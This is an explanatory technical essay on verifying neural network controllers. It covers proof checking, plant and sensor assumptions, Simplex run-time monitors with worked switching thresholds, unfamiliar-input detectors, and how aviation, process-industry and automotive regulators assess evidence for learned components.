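*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a version of Marabou that produces proofs for several piecewise-linear activation functions. The first checker for these proofs was part of Marabou. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), researchers have since written the first certified checker for neural network proofs, using a language in which the checker can be both run and proved correct.

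Proofs can become very long because large problems need many cases and verifiers tend to save every intermediate result in case the proof needs it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method for removing results that the final proof does not use. Simplifying the network first would shorten proofs further, but existing proof-producing tools don't support this. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving the claim for a simplified network and separately proving that the simplified network covers every behaviour of the original. That work is still in progress. Zhou and colleagues add that proof production is tied to particular verifiers, so it can't be used to check the many that don't support it.

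A checked proof covers only the network given to the verifier, and the program on the machine may still load the wrong weights or scale an input incorrectly. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues consider general software verification tools, which can analyse the code of the final platform. These tools are of limited use so far. Murray reports that they solve few instances of a benchmark that includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

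### Plant, sensors and timing

Engineers can test a plant model by recording the machine's motion and comparing each step with the model. Suppose the proof for the example loop allows growth factors from 1.2 to 1.3 and disturbances of up to 0.05. From a state of 0.5 and a command of −0.35, the next state must lie between 0.20 and 0.35. A recorded state of 0.40, measured accurately, would refute the model, so the proof would no longer apply to the machine.

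The states at which engineers record data matter as much as the amount they record. At a state of 0.02, a growth factor of 1.7 instead of 1.2 changes the next state by only 0.01, which a disturbance of 0.05 would hide. At 0.9, the difference is 0.45. A machine that works well spends most of its time near the target, so normal operation provides little data about the states where the proof matters most. The model can also become wrong later, as parts wear or the load changes. NASA's F-15 team discovered only after flight that its network had been trained on data for the wrong engine nozzles.

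A sensor can fail and still produce plausible readings. If the estimate in the example loop freezes at 0.3, the controller keeps sending −0.21. The state falls from 0.3 to −1.19 in six steps, while the estimate still looks normal.

Late commands can do as much damage. If every command in the example loop acts on the estimate from one step earlier, the loop becomes

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7x̂(k−1)

It still settles, but it oscillates on the way, and the ultimate bound rises from 1.4ε to about 4.1ε. With ε = 0.25, the deviation can exceed 1. With a delay of two steps, the loop is unstable and its oscillations grow by about 6 percent per step, even with perfect estimates. On the Mini Wheelbot, encoder readings can be ten command cycles old. (The ARCH-COMP results also showed that assumptions about when a controller updates can change a verdict.)

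A feedforward network performs the same calculations for every input, so its computing time varies little, whereas an optimisation may take longer on difficult inputs. Engineers can usually measure the network's computing time with confidence, but they also need to limit delays from communication and from other programs on the same processor.

### A trusted backup

Run-time monitors address the risk that a proof's premises fail during operation. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller, here the neural network, normally steers the plant. A monitor checks the state at every step and switches control to a simple backup controller before the state becomes unrecoverable. The safety proof then needs to cover only the monitor, the backup and the plant, because it allows the network to issue any command within the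 actuator's limits.

Suppose the plant from the earlier examples has a weak motor:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k),  |u(k)| ≤ 0.2

At x = 1, the strongest corrective command gives 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, so the state stays at 1. Above 1, the state grows whatever the controller does, but below 1 the backup can always reduce it. For example, the backup brings the state from 0.9 to the target in 13 steps, slowly at first and then faster.

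The monitor must switch before |x| reaches 2/3, because waiting until x = 1 would leave time for the network to issue the worst possible command. From a state x, that command leads to 1.2x + 0.2, which is below 1 only if x is below 2/3. If the monitor's reading may be wrong by 0.1, it must switch before the reading reaches 0.567, since the true state could then already be 0.667.

Switching delay and errors in the plant model reduce the limit further. If the switch to the backup takes effect one step late, the network may issue two bad commands, so the first must leave the state below 2/3. This requires 1.2x + 0.2 < 2/3, or x < 0.389. If the growth factor may be as high as 1.3, the backup can recover only from states below 0.667.

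| Condition | Reading at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|
| Exact reading, no delay | 0.667 |
| Reading error of up to 0.1 | 0.567 |
| Reading error of up to 0.1, one step late | 0.289 |
| Growth factor of up to 1.3, exact reading | 0.359 |
| Growth factor of up to 1.3, reading error of up to 0.1, one step late | 0.022 |

In the last case the network could hardly ever be in control. The Simplex architecture therefore still depends on premises about the plant, sensors and timing. For example, a monitor with a limit of 2/3 would be unsafe if the growth factor were really 1.3. But the proof that uses these premises is now much simpler, since it doesn't involve a neural network, and engineers can assume cautious values, though the system will then switch controllers more often.

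A less restrictive monitor checks each network command before passing it on. With an exact reading of x, it accepts any command for which |1.2x + u| is below 1. At x = 0.9, the network may stay in control as long as it commands less than −0.08. Barrier functions and the proved control envelopes that Teuber and colleagues used to verify networks can also serve as checks during operation. Either kind of monitor needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it returns control as soon as the state falls below the switching limit, the loop may alternate rapidly between the two controllers.

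NASA's F-15 had a related arrangement, a safety monitor that could disconnect the neural networks. The monitor did not prevent the oscillation in roll, which shows that limiting a network's output doesn't guarantee that the whole control loop will behave well.

Cofer, Amundson and colleagues demonstrated a fuller design in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), using an aircraft taxiing system with a neural network. Several monitors of different kinds watched the system, and software tools generated some of the critical components from formal specifications. The protected system remained safe in the demonstration despite defects in the network. In 2022, Cofer and colleagues reported a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with run-time protection. These demonstrations are good evidence that the switching can work on real problems, but they cover only the faults and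 conditions the team tested.

### How the monitor knows the state

The main objection to this approach is that the monitor needs the system's state as an input. In many systems, a network estimates the state because no simple sensor can measure it. If the monitor relies on the same network, an estimation error can give both the controller and the monitor the wrong state.

At x = 0.8, the estimator with the false equilibrium outputs 0.229, and the controller sends −0.16, which is within the weak motor's limit. The state stays at 0.8, beyond the point at which the monitor should switch, but the monitor doesn't switch because it reads 0.229.

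An independent sensor solves this problem even if it is much less accurate than the network. With an error of up to 0.1, it would read between 0.7 and 0.9, and the monitor would switch to the backup. The backup can use the same reading and, once the state is close to the target, keep it within 0.12 despite the error. The system then relies on the coarse sensor for safety and the network for precision. A taxiing aircraft could, for example, compare the position from its camera with one from satellite navigation.

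The independence of failures needs its own evidence, since two cameras may fail in the same fog and two networks may err on the same images. The earlier calculation for software versions showed that shared hard inputs can make joint failures a hundred times as common as they would be if failures were independent. A second sensor gives better protection if it works on a different physical principle than if it duplicates the first.

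Where no second sensor exists, a monitor can check whether successive estimates are consistent with the plant model. If nothing disturbs the plant, the quantity

r = x̂(k+1) − 1.2x̂(k) − u(k)

equals e(k+1) − 1.2e(k), where e is the estimator's error. It stays within 2.2ε if the estimator respects its limit of ε, so a larger value proves that the estimator has violated the limit. The frozen estimate of 0.3 gives r = 0.15, which this check detects if ε is below 0.068.

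A constant error is harder to detect because the two terms mostly cancel, leaving r = −0.2e. The check misses any constant error up to 11 times the permitted limit. At the false equilibrium, r is 0.114, so the check detects the fault if ε is 0.05 but not if it is 0.1.

Comparing estimates ten steps apart works much better, because the unstable plant would magnify a real deviation about sixfold in that time. The check then detects constant errors above 1.39ε. This improvement depends on an accurate plant model, because a constant disturbance of 0.05 produces the same estimates as a constant estimation error of 0.25. If the model allows such disturbances, no check on these estimates alone can rule out an error of that size, however long it runs. With ε = 0.05, the ten-step check would still detect the false equilibrium, and the backup could then recover from x = 0.8 if it had a correct reading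 of the state.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks the network's input instead of its output. It scores how unlike the training data each input is and raises an alarm if the score is too high. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but causes more false alarms. Liang, Li and Srikant published one such detector for image classifiers, ODIN, in 2018. In one test on small photographs, when set to accept 95 percent of images like those in training, ODIN also accepted 4.3 percent of images from a different collection, compared with 34.7 percent for an earlier method.

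Even the better figure would be a problem in a control loop, because rejecting 5 percent of familiar images at 20 images per second means one false alarm per second on average. The monitor could wait for three alarms in a row, which would reduce false alarms to about one every seven minutes if the errors were independent. But successive camera images are very similar, so a familiar scene that causes one false alarm will probably cause several. Waiting also delays the switch, and in the weak-motor example a delay of just one step lowers the limit from 0.567 to 0.289.

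A detector's miss rate is less reliable than its false-alarm rate. Engineers can measure false alarms on recordings of normal operation, and conformal prediction can set a threshold that limits them. But engineers can't sample from all the unfamiliar conditions that might occur. A detector that flags photographs from another collection as unfamiliar may still accept a runway seen through a dirty lens.

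The estimator can also be wrong on familiar inputs and right on unfamiliar ones. The false equilibrium lies between 0.75 and 0.85, well inside the range on which the estimator was trained, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to raise an alarm there. The methods are more useful together, because consistency checks or an independent sensor might catch that fault, while a detector might catch a strange image before it has affected the estimates for long.

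The backup has to work without the estimate that caused the alarm, whichever detector raised it. A taxiing aircraft can usually brake to a stop without knowing exactly where it is. The Mini Wheelbot can't do the same because it falls over without constant correction, and the unstable plant in the examples has no such option either. A detector keeps these systems safe only if a second source of state information is good enough for the backup to use.

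## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

A manufacturer with a proof, a set of test results and a run-time monitor still has to convince an authority that these are enough. Civil aviation has some of the most detailed rules for this, and the amount of evidence they require depends on how serious a failure would be.

### Severity, failure rates and rigour

Engineers first list the ways a function can fail and classify each failure by its worst effect. The class determines how often the failure may occur and how rigorously engineers must develop the software. The table gives the usual values for large airliners. Rules for small aircraft are more lenient.

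| Worst effect | Permitted rate per flight hour | Assurance level | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | Every condition that can change a decision |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | Every statement |
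| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 10⁻³ | D | No requirement |

For hardware, engineers calculate the failure rate from data on component failures. Software doesn't wear out, and testing cannot show a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, so authorities accept evidence of disciplined development instead. The standard DO-178C lists this evidence for each software level.

A neural network doesn't fit this division well, because it makes some errors even when every step of its development was correct. Suppose a network examines 20 camera images per second, or 72,000 per hour, and a single misread image could cause a major failure. Its error rate would have to be below 1.4 in 10 billion images. Few systems depend on a single image, but if a failure requires several consecutive errors, the safety assessment has to include how often errors occur together.

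### Full coverage from a single test

The last column of the table refers to structural coverage, which is how much of the program the tests have executed. Code that no test has reached may mean that a test is missing or that the code performs a function that is not in the requirements. A rule that switches on a balancing controller below a tilt of 30 degrees has two outcomes, so it needs at least two tests.

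A single test, x = 1, covers all the code in the estimator N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Both terms call the same function, which returns 0 if its input is negative and the input itself otherwise. The test calls this function with 1 and with −1, so it executes every statement and both branches. It would do the same if training had produced bad weights, because the program reads the weights as data.

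*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, likewise notes that one test case can give 100 percent coverage of a network. According to slides from Collins Aerospace (2023), coverage also cannot detect unintended behaviour or insufficient training data. Measuring coverage of the combinations of active and inactive units would be stricter, but even a single layer can have billions of combinations.

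### Learning assurance and the operational design domain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adds a process called learning assurance to the existing rules. Developers use it to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained network meets its requirements, generalises to new inputs and tolerates disturbances. They still follow the conventional process for the rest of the system, but add a second sequence of steps for data, training and verification. EASA calls the combination a W-shaped process.

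The evidence has to refer to a stated set of conditions. In its Concept Paper for machine learning, Issue 02 (2024), EASA calls these conditions the operational domain when they apply to the whole system and the operational design domain (ODD) when they apply to the learned part.

Suppose a camera system has to detect other aircraft up to 5 kilometres away in daylight. The network receives only pixels, so its operational design domain (ODD) has to specify how small an aircraft may appear in the image. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a wingspan of 10 metres covers 10 pixels at 2 kilometres and 4 at 5 kilometres. If the ODD starts at 10 pixels, evidence that the network works within it doesn't support the claim that the system can detect this aircraft at 5 kilometres. The ODD also has to cover contrast, the position of the sun and dirt on the lens.

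As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, EASA's objectives require developers to:

- check that the data are correct and cover the ODD;
- measure performance on data kept separate from training;
- give quantified limits on how well the network generalises;
- show that small disturbances and unusual conditions do not make it fail;
- show that converting the network for the aircraft's computer does not degrade its behaviour.

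A worst-case error bound over the whole ODD would address much of this list, since it limits the error on both unseen and disturbed inputs. The last objective would still need the kind of rounding analysis described earlier. But Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods and run-time monitors among the emerging techniques that EASA is still exploring as acceptable evidence. An applicant therefore has to agree with the authority on what a proof establishes.

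### What a generalisation bound can deliver

A generalisation bound limits the difference between a network's error rate on its data and its error rate on new inputs from the same source. The simplest version counts every network that training could have produced. If there are H of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate of whichever network training selects exceeds its rate on n training samples by at most

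√((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

One of the ACAS Xu networks has about 13,000 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, H is at most 2 to the power 416,000, and ln H is about 288,000. Limiting the difference to one percentage point with 95 percent confidence requires 1.44 billion samples. With fewer than 144,000 samples, the formula gives a limit above 100 percentage points, which places no constraint on the difference.

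Testing on a separate data set requires far fewer samples. If the developers fix the network before they look at the test data, H is 1, and the same limit requires about 15,000 samples. More refined theory lowers the first figure, but that figure is nearly 100,000 times the second. Both bounds limit only how often errors occur, not how large they can be.

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways to meet such objectives. EASA (2024) describes three topics: whether data are representative, how to guarantee generalisation, and how robust the model and the learning algorithm are. A model is robust if a small change in its input changes its output only slightly, while a learning algorithm is robust if a small change in the training data produces nearly the same network. A model can be robust even when the learning algorithm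 is not, for example if training twice on slightly different data gives two smooth functions that disagree.

The consortium of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis evaluated methods on complex aviation examples and proposed a development workflow based on the W-shaped process. EASA used the first findings in Issue 02. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues still described the means of demonstrating generalisation as a subject of investigation in 2025.

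### ForMuLA: checking a remaining-life estimator

EASA and Collins Aerospace examined formal methods in ForMuLA, a joint study published in 2023. Their example was a convolutional network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing from a recent series of condition indicators, which are numbers calculated from sensor data such as vibration. Maintenance staff could use the estimate to decide when to replace the bearing.

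The true remaining life is unknown until the bearing fails, so the study turned engineering expectations into properties that a verifier can check. One is stability, which requires that for every input change d with no component larger than δ,

|N(x + d) − N(x)| ≤ ε

Another is monotonicity. If an indicator of damage rises and everything else stays the same, the estimated remaining life must not increase.

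Collins supplied its remaining-life networks to the verification competition as a benchmark, in which the stability and monotonicity properties are local. Each proof covers every small change around one recorded input sequence x, which testing could not do, but sequences far from all the recorded ones remain unchecked. The network's output at x, N(x), is a fixed number, so a verifier only has to bound the output on a small box around x. Proving either property for every pair of inputs in the domain is much harder because it requires two copies of the network and twice as many varying inputs.

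Proving both properties over the whole domain would not bound the estimator's error, because an estimator that always predicts 500 hours would satisfy both. Checking these properties can expose some kinds of unintended behaviour, but showing that the estimator is accurate requires separate statistical evidence from bearings with known lifetimes.

### The state of the European rules

The European framework was still incomplete in October 2026. EASA sorts applications by the human's role: assistance for a person (Level 1), cooperation under human oversight (Level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (Level 3).

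| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 as early guidance | Levels 1 and 2, mainly offline supervised learning |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed on 10 November 2025, comments closed in March 2026 | General requirements for Levels 1 and 2 |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Released on 3 June 2026, comments due by 12 August | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
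| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Offline supervised learning up to assurance level C |

NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, is a draft rule. It proposes detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). AVweb reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to the public comments, and that a second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

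Proposed Issue 03 completes the planned technical scope of EASA's guidance, according to the agency's announcement (EASA (2026)). It adds reinforcement learning, which matters for control because many learned controllers improve by trial and error and have no list of correct commands to compare with. Verifiers can analyse such a network like any other, since a proof depends only on the finished weights, but a process based on checking labelled data needs new objectives to cover it.

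ED-324, which SAE International publishes as ARP6983, is meant to be the common industry standard on both sides of the Atlantic. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide deck from the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee, gave June 2026 as the target date and mentioned about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft. The committee also plans a separate analysis of what reinforcement learning would require, due in mid-2027.

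The first version will exclude networks that keep learning in operation, like those on NASA's F-15. It will also exclude levels A and B, because the committee has no agreed guidance for them. EASA also plans not to accept learned components at these levels at first. Many of the controllers that researchers are trying to prove stable would fall under these levels, because a failure of primary flight control can be catastrophic. There is currently no agreed way to get such a controller approved, even with a stability proof.

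### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts with individual applications and expects general standards to follow. An applicant proposes evidence for a particular product, and the applicant and the FAA record their agreement in an issue paper.

Collins Aerospace used this process for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact network replaces an algorithm that needs too much computation, as do the networks that imitate model predictive control. The function is at level D because it only gives advice. Collins described the network, its ODD, the data, the training and the test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that defines how this evidence can satisfy the rules. This settles how to show compliance, a step that comes before product approval. The network is also relatively easy to verify because engineers can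 run the original algorithm on any input to find the correct answer.

The FAA has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence:

| Characteristic | Closest idea in the earlier sections |
|---|---|
| Precision | Error on the available data |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operating domain |
| Expected error | Average error on new inputs |
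| Level of confidence | Confidence attached to a statistical estimate |
| Sensitivity | Lipschitz constant or local stability |
| Data completeness | Coverage of the domain by samples |

None of these is a worst-case error bound. A Lipschitz constant and complete data could together provide one, as in the grid argument, but an applicant could satisfy the list with averages. Averages may be reasonable evidence for advice on cruising altitudes, but not for an estimator in a control loop.

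In one respect, the FAA's position suits formal proofs better than the draft standard does. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency is concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the finished product. A proved bound is evidence about the finished network and remains valid even if the development records are poor.

The FAA sponsors research into ways to organise such evidence. Paul, Prince and colleagues apply an approach called Overarching Properties to a system that aligns an aircraft with a runway. The approach replaces a fixed list of development steps with an argument for three properties: the specification describes what users need, the implementation satisfies it, and anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. A verifier's result would support the second property but cannot support the first, because a network can provably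 meet the wrong requirement. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluates current verification and validation methods for uses including flight control and collision avoidance.

### The first expected approval

PilotEye, developed by the Swiss company Daedalean with the avionics manufacturer Avidyne, has long been the leading candidate for the first certified safety-critical product based on machine learning. It uses a camera and neural networks to detect aircraft, birds and other hazards, and alerts the pilot. It supplements existing traffic-detection equipment and does not steer the aircraft.

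The expected approval date for Daedalean's PilotEye has slipped repeatedly. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that the company expected approval by early 2025. In sponsored content published by AIN (2025), Daedalean expected it by the end of that year, at level C, with the FAA and EASA working in parallel. When Destinus, a maker of unmanned aircraft, completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026, Aerospace Testing International's report mentioned no approval. In September, Siff's *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (2026) listed PilotEye among the AI products coming to general aviation. No certificate appears to have been publicly announced.

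Most of the public information about Daedalean's evidence comes from the company. Its chief executive told Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that Daedalean collected flight data over different regions of Europe and the United States, trained the networks, tested them on a separate dataset and then fixed the weights. Two of four regulatory audits were complete by mid-2025, and AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* lists summer 2025 as the start of the third. The first two audits usually cover planning and development, and the third covers verification results, so the completed audits provide little evidence of how well the networks perform.

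The chief executive also stresses that the system is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Determinism makes tests repeatable and lets engineers reproduce a failure, but does not make the output correct.

### A standard for run-time monitors

ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for aircraft systems that rely on run-time monitors. It covers the Simplex architecture and sets requirements for the monitor, the switching and the backup.

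Neither EASA nor the FAA grants a neural network a lower assurance level just because it is a small part of a larger system, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The applicant has to justify the lower level by showing that the monitor switches in time and does not share the network's errors.

### Process plants and road vehicles

In the process industry, IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems, such as an automatic shutdown that closes a valve when pressure rises too high. It assigns each safety function an integrity level. At level 3, for example, a function that acts only on demand may fail in at most one demand in 1,000. The standard has no requirements specific to neural networks, so it doesn't forbid them by name or explain how to show that one reaches a given level.

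Industrial plants can often avoid the question of what evidence regulators would accept for a neural network, because they keep the safety system separate from ordinary control. A neural controller can regulate the process while a conventional shutdown system protects the plant from the controller's errors. A bounded-performance proof is still useful, since frequent shutdowns are expensive even if nobody is hurt.

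In a comparable case, CERN engineers studied a neural controller for the cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider, intended to run on programmable logic controllers, which are rugged industrial computers. A fault could interrupt an installation that has to run almost continuously. The engineers defined properties the network should satisfy and compared ways to verify it, including the general software verification tools mentioned earlier.

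Car manufacturers work with two established standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise without one. The false equilibrium falls under ISO 21448, because the computer executes the network exactly as designed. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI components in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the component, show that the data suit those requirements, and combine the evidence in a safety argument. It sets no universal error limit for networks.

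ISO/IEC 24029 is the closest of these documents to the methods in the earlier sections. Its second part, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, including how to state a property and the input region on which it should hold. The user has to choose both, so a company could follow the method correctly and still prove stability only for input changes too small to matter on the road.
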